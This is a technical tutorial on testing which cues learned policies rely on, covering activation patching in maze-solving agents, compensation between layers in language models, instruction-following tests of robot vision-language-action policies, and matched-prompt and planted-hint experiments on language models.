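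They concluded that the agent does not represent these goals linearly. But steering can fail even when a policy depends on the cue. Suppose a layer has two units, $h_1 = c + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $c$ is the cue and $n$ is unrelated variation. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ equals the cue, so a probe finds the direction $(1, -1)$. If the action depends on the sum $h_1 + h_2 = c + 2n$, changing the cue changes the action. Steering along $(1, -1)$ raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the action stay the same.

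The researchers had more success with the agent's weights. They retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred some of the changed weights to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copies. This shows that changing a small share of the weights can install a new behaviour, but not that the original agent had used those weights to pursue the same goal.

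### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run:

1. Choose two inputs, A and B, that differ in one cue and lead to different actions.
2. Run the network on both and save the activity at the chosen place.
3. Run it on A again, but overwrite the activity at that place with the values from B.
4. Let the later layers run normally and record the action.
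5. As a control, repeat with activity from an input that has the same cue value as A but differs in other ways.

Let $m$ be a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of going left. The share of the cue's effect that the patch reproduces is

$$\rho = \frac{m(A \leftarrow B) - m(A)}{m(B) - m(A)},$$

where $A \leftarrow B$ is the run on A with activity from B. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.95 under a green lamp and 0.05 under a blue one. If patching a few units from the blue run into the green run lowers the probability to 0.50, then $\rho = (0.50 - 0.95)/(0.05 - 0.95) = 0.5$.

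The patch must be small to be informative. If all the information passes through one layer, copying the whole layer always gives $\rho = 1$, because the later layers then receive the same input as in run B.

### The cheese channels in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* applies this method to one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the maze. The researchers looked at these grids as the cheese moved and found 11 channels with high values at its location.

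They then replaced the 11 channels' activity with activity from other mazes and checked the mouse's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The other maze had different walls in both conditions, so the 11% shows that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location. The 60% of cases without a change are not necessarily evidence that the channels fail to encode that location, because many cheese positions call for the same move and the mouse often ignores distant cheese.

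A second test averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location differed. The difference is small, partly because the average includes many squares where the cheese's location doesn't affect the right move. The researchers call the result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

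### Sending the mouse somewhere else

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They set a single value in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching a target square, and the mouse often went towards that square. To measure this, they took the shortest path of $t$ steps to the target and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left( \prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/t}.$$

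The root makes long and short paths comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average per-step probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds over a path. If every step had these probabilities, the chance of walking ten steps straight to the target would be $0.647^{10} \approx 1.3\%$ when editing channel 55 and $0.695^{10} \approx 2.6\%$ when editing all 11. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target.

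Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese. This is likely, but a single raised value is also a crude imitation of the activity real cheese produces, which could explain part of the difference.

They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activity without cheese from the activity with cheese, both recorded at the mouse's starting square. Subtracting this vector throughout the run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. At the starting square this has to work, because the subtraction gives exactly the activity for a maze without cheese:

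$$h_{\text{cheese}} - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}}) = h_{\text{none}}.$$

The intervention also worked at later squares, and in other mazes where the cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. The vector therefore seems to control whether the network detects cheese at a particular place, rather than how strongly the mouse pursues it.

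### Switching off one channel

A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, started by comparing two mazes that differed by a single wall. In one, the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese, and in the other it had to go right. Activity in channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, differed greatly between the two mazes. In mazes like those in training, high total activity in this channel almost always meant the cheese lay upwards. When the cheese was outside its usual region, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes with high total activity, and usually missed the cheese.

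If the channel pushes the mouse upwards, switching it off should help the mouse reach cheese in the bottom right corner. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese there, setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. Zeroing another channel of similar strength would have been a useful control.

Zero is a reasonable replacement for channel 121, which is often close to zero in normal runs. Channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero would give the later layers values they don't normally receive.

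### Networks that compensate

Removing part of a network may have little effect because later parts make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts asking for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the score of the word the model had originally ranked first.

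They distinguish two effects. Let $Y$ be the word's score, $A$ the layer's output, $\tilde a$ the replacement, and $m$ the original activity in the rest of the network, $M$:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(do(A = \tilde a)) - Y,$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(do(A = \tilde a, M = m)) - Y.$$

The total effect of a change includes the responses of later layers, while the direct effect is measured with those layers held fixed. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although damage to one layer could have made it larger by spoiling the layers after it. When the researchers removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Other late layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less.

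In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 10 points to a word's score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would greatly underestimate what the layer does in normal use. The model was never trained with parts switched off at random, so such training can't explain the compensation.

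Layers also counteract each other in an intact network. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven language model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. If both contributions are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

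When Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added something in the same direction, most strongly in the early layers. A weak response to steering may therefore mean the next layer has cancelled the edit. They caution that large edits put the model in states that never occur in training or normal use.

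### Activity that no input would produce

Patching part of a layer mixes activity from two runs, and the mixture may be unnatural, just as shuffling a data table can produce records of pregnant men. It can even make an unused cue look important. Suppose a layer has two units. The first encodes the cue as −1 or +1, but it has no effect on later layers. The second drives the action, but is always 0 in normal runs.

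An experimenter patches only the direction $(1, 1)$, which mixes the layer's two units. Input A gives $(-1, 0)$ and input B gives $(1, 0)$. The patch adds $(1, 1)$ to A's activity to match B along this direction, giving $(0, 1)$. This activates the second unit and changes the action, even though the cue has no effect through this layer in normal use. Copying the whole layer would have given $(1, 0)$ and correctly shown no effect. Patching ordinary activity can therefore still produce an off-distribution result, so the experimenter should check that the patched values and their combinations occur in normal runs.

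### Stating the assumptions

A patching result supports a causal claim only under certain conditions, called identification assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers rarely state these assumptions, and they list three for patching: the chosen parts include every route by which the cue takes effect, the patch does not activate routes that are normally idle, and the behavioural measure captures the property of interest. The first assumption fails for the 11 cheese channels if the network also tracks cheese in other ways, as the maze researchers believe, though the channels can still be one of the routes.

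Lin and Liu checked ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight wholly or partly treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions the claim needs. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is.

They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. This adds little, because the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

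The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
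5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They consider three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that researchers may use any causal framework and need only state what their interventions already require. The third is that the new sections could become boilerplate. They accept this risk and would rely on reviewers to catch it.

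### Susceptibilities

Patching changes a network's activity while its weights stay fixed. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the weights relate to the situations an agent trains on. A susceptibility measures how the effective complexity of one part of the network, such as a layer, would change if training included more episodes from a particular starting state.

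To estimate it, they sample many slightly altered versions $w$ of the trained weights $w^*$. Let $G$ be the regret, the gap between the best possible return and the policy's return, and $G^1$ the regret when every episode starts in the chosen state. For a part $C$ of the network, the estimate is

$$\hat\chi_C = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\delta_C(w)\,[G(w) - G(w^*)],\; G^1(w) - G(w)\big),$$

where $\delta_C$ restricts the first term to changes in $C$. A positive value means that more training episodes from that state would make $C$ more complex.

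One study applied this to a mouse on an open grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, whatever it saw, then to go to the corner, and finally to go to the cheese. Even in the first stage, one group of starting states stood out: those where the mouse started along the left wall with the cheese just to the right of the corner, or along the top wall with the cheese just below the corner. From these states, a mouse that only moves up and left ends up one square from the cheese, which may be why they mattered.

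Elliott and colleagues then removed these states from training, and the share of runs that reached the final stage fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. When they instead removed the mirror-image states at the opposite corner as a control, the share was 89.0%. This is good evidence that learning depended on the first set of states, but it does not show which cues the finished policy depends on.

The researchers tested the finished policy by measuring how strongly they had to steer the network before it stopped choosing a move towards the cheese. For mice trained with the cheese placed uniformly at random, susceptibilities often stood out for starts in one or two directions from the cheese, such as directly to its right. In 76% of 79 training runs, starts in those directions were harder to disrupt at the last layer before the action output. But among mice trained with the cheese in the corner half the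 time, starts to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to disrupt in nearly all runs, including those where their susceptibilities had not stood out.

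## A worked case: do robot policies follow their instructions?

Researchers have used most of the procedures described so far to test whether robots act on written instructions. The robots in these studies run vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a sentence such as "put the bowl on the stove" and output arm movements. Developers usually start from a model that already processes images and text, then train it to copy recorded demonstrations. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, but the scene often shows what the task is too, so a policy that succeeds may be relying on the instruction or on the scene.

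### Which scenes reveal the task

Most of the tests use the same four LIBERO suites as the robot-arm ablations described earlier, with ten tasks in each.

| Suite | How the tasks differ | Does the scene reveal the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Different things to do in one shared scene | No |
| Object | A different target object, each with its own set of surrounding objects | Yes |
| Spatial | The same goal from different starting layouts | Yes |
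| Long | Different tasks with several steps | Usually |

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible shifts in where the objects start. A policy could therefore score well on three of the four suites by recognising the scene and repeating the movement it saw there in training.

### Blanking the instruction

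Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm. It lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points across ten policies, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. The policy might have understood the reworded sentences, picked out a few keywords, or hardly used the instruction at all. To find out, the team replaced the instruction with an empty one, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite stayed about the same.

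Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense. Given "fdsgfdsgsd", a policy still reached for the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, along nearly the same path as before. They showed this on a single illustrative task and did not count how often it happened over many runs.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that such models tend to ignore instructions completely is too broad. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from three trained policies on all four suites. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a policy without instructions from the start. The table gives success rates in percent, with the instruction and then without it.

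| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0, removed at test | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5, removed at test | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |
| Policy trained without instructions | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 97.4 → 9.8 | 92.0 → 86.0 |

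Every policy needs the instruction on Goal. (Fei and colleagues had reported a marked drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on Long, where Fang and colleagues found a small one.)

Lian and colleagues also trained a policy without instructions on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs, compared with 47.8% for a policy trained with instructions. This shows that a policy can do almost as well on these tasks without instructions. Like other retraining tests, it doesn't show whether a policy trained with instructions uses them.

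In the Object column, a policy trained without instructions solves 99.6% of runs, so the scene alone is almost always enough. Yet blanking π0's instruction cuts its success rate to 26.8%. Either π0 depends on the instruction even though the scene would be enough, or an empty instruction is so unfamiliar that it disrupts the policy. Blanking the instruction can't show which explanation is right.

### Why a policy might ignore the sentence

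Lian and colleagues explain the neglect of instructions by how people collect robot data. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. Once the image is known, the information that the instruction and the action share has an upper limit:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v),$$

where $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If ten instructions are equally common in one scene, as on Goal, this uncertainty is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. If every scene comes with only one instruction, it is zero, and the sentence adds nothing to the image.

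The formula describes the training data, and a policy can fit that data by following either the image or the instruction, as with the floor and the pill in the matched mazes. The formula therefore does not establish Lian and colleagues' conclusion that a model trained on such data cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies. To find out which cue a policy follows, someone has to test it with an image and an instruction that disagree.

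### Swapping the instruction

Fei and colleagues changed the target to another object in the same scene, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success at the new task fell nearly to zero, and in the runs they inspected, the arm still tended to move toward the original target.

Fang and colleagues turned this into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which scores each run on both the instructed task and the task the policy had learned in that scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of runs and the learned one in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. The benchmark also records whether the gripper touched the instructed object, since a policy can reach the right object and still fail the task. On the tasks with new spatial targets, π0 touched the right object in 70.9% of runs but finished the task in only 34.4%.

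Some of these instructions asked for tasks or objects that the policies had never trained on, so a failure could also mean that the policy lacked the skill. Fang and colleagues found that the familiar object also contributed to the failures, since removing it from the scene raised average success at the instructed task from 20% to 40%. Removing an unrelated object as a sham edit would have shown how much of that gain came from a less cluttered table.

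The most complete test comes from Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. They ran OpenVLA-OFT for 21,350 episodes and π0.5 for another 5,400:

1. Start from the initial state of one task.
2. Give the policy the instruction for another task from the same suite that is possible in that scene.
3. Repeat with six versions of the sentence: the original, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, its content words only, random letters, and an empty string.
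4. After every step, check the goal conditions of all the tasks, and record the first task that the policy completes.

On Goal, the table shows how often each policy completed the instructed task, in percent.

| Version of the swapped instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Content words only | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
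| Random letters or empty | 10–13 | 7–12 |

On Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of runs and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%, whichever version of the instruction it received. When a clear instruction named another object in view, the policy still acted on the familiar one.

These figures come from separate copies of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on each suite, so the Object copy might have been unable to use instructions. Xie and Alanwar therefore tested a single copy trained on all four suites. It completed the instructed task in 98% of swapped runs on Goal and 0% on Object. The Goal result serves as a positive control for the Object result because it shows that this copy can use instructions.

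However, all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the layout doesn't indicate which one to do, and the swapped sentence creates a combination much like those in training. The Goal runs are therefore not really a cue conflict. On Object, the swap pairs a familiar sentence with a layout it never appeared with in training. A policy could fail there because it relies on the layout or because it handles new combinations badly. But a policy that only handled new combinations badly would not keep completing the scene's usual task almost every time.

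The second policy, π0.5, behaved differently. On Object, it completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped runs, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The instruction clearly affects it, but not reliably. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference between the two policies to their training, but their designs also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

### A default task that looked like guessing

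Given random letters in place of the instruction on Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in about one run in ten. Xie and Alanwar checked every task's goal and found that the policy carried out one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, whatever the original instruction had been. From the success rate alone, one could not have told whether the policy was doing this, choosing among the ten tasks at random, or still using a little information from the sentence.

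A policy that always does the same default task gets the same score as one that guesses. Ten starting states with nine swapped instructions each give 90 combinations, and nine of these ask for the default task, so always doing that task scores $9/90 = 10\%$. The 10% scores on Goal in the earlier tests without instructions could have come from either behaviour.

The averages on Spatial also hid differences between tasks. With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61 to 64% of runs overall, but on any given task it generally either succeeded consistently or failed consistently.

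### The coloured tag that the policy did not learn

OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction where only the instruction identified the task, and ignored it where the layout identified the task. That fits Lian and colleagues' explanation, but the suites also differ in objects, layouts and movements. To test the explanation, Xie and Alanwar changed the Goal training data so that the image revealed the task there too.

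They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on the Goal demonstrations twice. For one run, they painted a small square in the corner of every main-camera frame, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The other run had no squares. If a policy stops depending on its instruction whenever the image identifies the task, the policy trained with squares should have behaved like the Object policy.

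The tag had little effect on what the policy did. When the tag indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy trained with tags followed the instruction in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for the policy trained without them. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy trained with tags completed the task shown by the tag in 7 to 8% of runs, compared with 3 to 6% for the policy trained without them. Removing the tag, or switching it to match the instruction, changed no result by more than 5 percentage points.

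The tag named the task in every training frame and reached the policy's input, but the policy did not use it, even when the sentence was gibberish. This counts against the strong reading of the formula above. The tag made $H(\ell \mid v)$ zero, yet the policy still depended almost entirely on the sentence.

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the instruction had an advantage because the base model could already connect sentences to actions, so the policy could use the instruction to fit the demonstrations before the tag had any chance to help. This is plausible, but they did not train a version with tags and unreadable instructions. That positive control would have shown whether the policy could learn to use such a small square at all in 15,005 training steps that adjusted only part of the network.

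### Keeping the sentence and changing the image

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a small policy on short movements in a single direction, such as lowering an object towards a target. They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed, and measured the direction of the predicted path in 100 cases per condition. The last column shows the average cosine similarity to the demonstrated movement.

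| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Similarity to demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| The one originally paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| From the same scene, but not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

Chance is 50%. The policy had seemed to follow instructions almost perfectly, but much of that depended on having the matching image.

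The replaced images may contradict the robot's own record of its position, which could make the predicted paths erratic. But this would not obviously make them lean towards the opposite direction, as they did in the last row. The score there was 35%, and a policy choosing between the two directions at random would score that low only about 0.2% of the time. The lean was mild, though. If the policy had exactly reversed its movement in the other 65% of cases, the average similarity would have been about −0.3 instead of 0.03.

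### Sentences that trigger familiar movements

A policy can respond to a sentence without combining it correctly with the scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, altered the instructions or layouts in 381 runs of π0.5 and labelled what the arm did:

- in 52%, it repeated the movement for the original task;
- in 15%, it carried out another task from training;
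- in 27%, it followed the new requirement, or nearly did;
- in 4%, it did nothing coherent.

The few remaining runs mixed familiar movements. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and mostly agreed on which ones followed familiar behaviour.

The runs in which π0.5 switched to another familiar task matter most. The altered sentence changed the policy's behavior, so that behavior depended on the language input, but the result was still wrong. A success rate would not have distinguished these runs from other failures.

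The policy also still used its cameras to guide the arm, even when it chose the wrong target. In nine runs, Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also moved the one now standing in the usual place. Each time, the arm went to that object's new position, even though the instruction named the other object.

In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced each instruction in the LIBERO benchmark with an arbitrary learned code that identified the task without words. Average success was 96.6% with the codes, 97.6% with sentences and 68.5% with neither. Following instructions on this benchmark may therefore require little more than recognising ten task labels per suite.

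If training lets each sentence stand for one movement, pairing each sentence with more than one movement should help. Chen and colleagues trained on the original demonstrations together with mirrored versions, in which the same sentence requires a different movement. π0.5's average success with object positions swapped rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success at unseen positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40. Unlike the coloured tag, this change to the training data changed which cues the policy combined.

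Chen and colleagues also had to correct how LIBERO-PRO delivers instructions to the policies. A policy will appear to ignore an edited instruction that never reaches it, so an experimenter should check the exact text the policy receives.

### Patching the effect of the instruction

Two studies examined how instructions affect actions inside the network. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched the action-generating parts of π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7. They used 10,000 recorded steps from the Long suite and corrupted the instructions in five ways: synonyms, more general words, reversed directions, objects absent from the scene, and an empty string. They then estimated how restoring each layer's activity under the original instruction would change the error relative to the demonstrated action.

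Reversing a direction, such as replacing "left" with "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had a much smaller effect. In GR00T, the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym, which would be unexpected if the model used the object's name to identify its target.

Most of these estimates use gradients to approximate the effect of each patch instead of running it. When Wulff and Cangelosi ran real patches on some layers, the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects with opposite signs. The ranking of the corruptions is therefore much better supported for GR00T than for π0.5.

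The error measure is also limited, as the paper acknowledges, because it compares every action with the original demonstration. Changing "left plate" to "right plate" therefore raises the error both for a policy that correctly reaches right and for one that is merely confused. The study shows that the words influence the action, but not that the policy uses them properly.

As the arm moved, Chen and colleagues replaced the internal state that π0.5 uses to generate actions with the state from the start of another task, repeating this at every step. In 109 of 200 runs the arm ended nearer the other task's object, compared with none of 200 control runs. But the transplanted state included the other task's image as well as its instruction, so the instruction alone may not have caused the change. In a second test, they kept the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to produce the state.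 The predicted movement shifted towards the new task's demonstration more than towards those of other tasks, with average similarities of 0.44 and 0.18.

### Corrections during a task

People also use language to tell a robot how to do something, such as to grasp a carrot by its green end. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether five policies controlling a simulated arm follow such instructions. They collected failed runs and had another model watch each one and write a correction. They restarted each run from the same initial state in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction, or with an inverted correction that reversed its advice. The figures are percentages of failed runs that succeeded after the restart.

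| Policies | New seed only | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies (390 runs) | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two designed to follow instructions better (294 runs) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The corrected runs did worse than simple retries, but this doesn't show that the corrections were harmful, because the retries had a fresh seed and the corrected runs kept the seed that had already led to failure. The inverted correction is a better control because it has the same seed, a similar form and the opposite content. The difference between good and inverted corrections was not statistically significant for any of the five policies.

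Advice given while the arm was moving did not help either. Average success for the general policies went from 69.4% to 68.2% when a monitoring model added a correction each time it detected a failure, and fell to 56.5% when the model issued a new instruction at every check. Some of that advice may have been wrong, so these runs are weaker evidence about whether the policies follow instructions.

Success is also an indirect measure, because an arm can follow a correction and still drop the carrot. Park and colleagues therefore compared the arm's path under each correction with its path under the inverted version. With the original policies, the paths differed in the specified direction in about 53% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers retrained the policies with sentences describing each stage of the movement, such as moving left or closing the gripper, the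 figure rose to about 84%. Task success did not consistently improve, so a test that measured only success would have missed most of this change.

The retrained policies responded to only a narrow range of instructions. In one task, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and only the instruction specified which side was open. Every successful run passed over the barrier, so no policy had followed the instruction. When the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, the retrained policies did no better than chance. Their training sentences had mostly described directions of movement and seldom mentioned parts of objects.

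### What blanking the instruction left open

OpenVLA-OFT's continued success on Object without an instruction had at least three possible explanations. The policy might have been unable to use instructions at all, it might have ignored them only where the layout was enough, or it might have normally followed them and used the layout as a backup when they were missing. Swapping the instructions ruled out the backup explanation, because the policy still acted on the layout when given a clear instruction. The copy trained on all four suites followed swapped instructions on Goal, which ruled out a general inability. The remaining explanation is that the policy can use instructions but ignores them where the layout reveals the task. Running more episodes of the ablation could not have established this, because removing the instruction makes it impossible to see whether the policy would have followed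 it.

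## Testing what a language-model agent responds to

A language-model agent receives its instructions, documents and tool descriptions as text, so an experimenter can edit them in seconds and run the agent again without a simulator. But the same prompt can produce different answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A single edit can also change a prompt's tone, length and apparent purpose at once. For example, replacing "check this invoice" with "audit this invoice for fraud" changes the task and also hints that something is wrong.

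### Matched prompts

The basic experiment compares prompts that differ only in the cue:

1. Write one prompt with the cue and one without it, or with the cue reversed.
2. Write several neutral rewordings of similar size that leave the cue unchanged. These are the sham edits.
3. Sample every prompt many times with the same settings.
4. Classify the answers by a fixed rule, without looking at which prompt produced them.
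5. Compare the answer rates, and check that the cue changes them more than the rewordings do.

Small samples can make a cue appear to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a certain answer half the time, whether or not the prompt contains the cue. With ten samples of each prompt, the cue will appear to raise the rate by 50 percentage points or more about one time in 50. With 30 samples of each, that happens less than one time in 10,000.

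In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment. In their system, one language model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses and tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually for $1 to $2 per investigation. For their evaluation data, they sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate changed by 15 points or less.

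One investigation concerned a mistake by Google's Gemma-3-27B. A program contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The system tried these edits, among others:

| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Function shown without the surrounding code | 93% |
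| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Parameters renamed `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Parameters renamed `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Parameters renamed `a` and `b` | 3% |

Gemma's answer depended more on the parameter names than on the arithmetic. Deleting the surrounding code works as a sham edit because it is a much bigger change than renaming two parameters, yet the error remained. The error comes from names that suggest the ends of a range rather than from descriptive names in general, since `multiplier` and `offset` are also descriptive.

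Tool descriptions can be cues too. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and when the researchers changed that default, the behaviour disappeared. Without this test, it would have been plausible that Gemma chose the name as an example because xqc is a famous streamer.

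Some answers change after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues describe a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording. They filtered out such cases, along with edits that changed several things at once. Neutral rewordings can reveal these unstable answers, because they will change the name as often as changing the cue does. When a language model writes the edits, rewriting each text twice, as described earlier for reward models, can cancel some of the side effects.

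### Planted cues

Researchers often plant a cue whose content they control. Karvonen and colleagues added one of five to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge:

- a professor's opinion that a certain option is right;
- a check mark after one of the options;
- a comment in the style of computer code marking the correct answer as hidden from the model;
- a user's recollection of the answer from school;
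- a claim that the model itself gave that answer earlier.

They sampled each question ten times with the cue and ten times without it. A question qualified only if the model gave the cued answer in at least 60% of the responses with the cue. If the cue raised the rate of that answer by at least 50 percentage points, the question counted as one where removing the cue would change the answer. If the rate differed by 15 points or less, it counted as one where removal would make no difference. They discarded the questions in between and kept 150 of each kind for each model.

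They then showed each model one of its answers that agreed with the cue and asked whether it would have answered differently without the cue. They also put the question to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to copies of the original models that they had trained on tens of thousands of similar predictions. The table shows how often each answered yes.

| Who predicted | Answer would change | Answer would not change |
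|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, about itself | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 83% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, about itself | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 45% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 3% |

The small model answered yes nearly every time, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. The large one usually answered that it did not depend on the cue, and was right 59% of the time. Training raised these figures to 65% and 72%, but the outside model still did better on both. In a separate experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same data, so there was no sign that it had information about itself that the other model lacked. Asking a model what influenced it is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with the cue removed.

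The design may have helped Claude Opus 4.8. The cues pointed to random options, including correct ones, and a model is more likely to give a correct answer than a wrong one without a cue. A judge who knows the subject can therefore guess that a correct answer would have stayed the same without the cue.

### Correct and incorrect hints

A model whose answer matches a hint may have reached that answer independently. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) count a model as relying on a hint only if adding the hint changes its answer to the hinted one. One small model they tested agreed with a correct hint on 75.0% of common-sense questions. Without the hint, it gave the hinted answer on 68.3% of them, so the hint raised agreement by only 6.7 percentage points.

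Incorrect hints make dependence easier to see, because a model seldom arrives at a particular wrong answer without a hint. When given no hint, two of the model types that Ferreira and colleagues studied gave the same answer as a randomly chosen wrong hint on less than 1% of maths problems and less than 10% of common-sense questions. The rate at which a model agrees with wrong hints is therefore close to a direct measure of their effect. However, a capable model may recognise that a hint is false. Karvonen and colleagues could not build their set from wrong answers because Qwen3.5-397B rarely gave one consistently, and when it did, the official answer often seemed to be mistaken.

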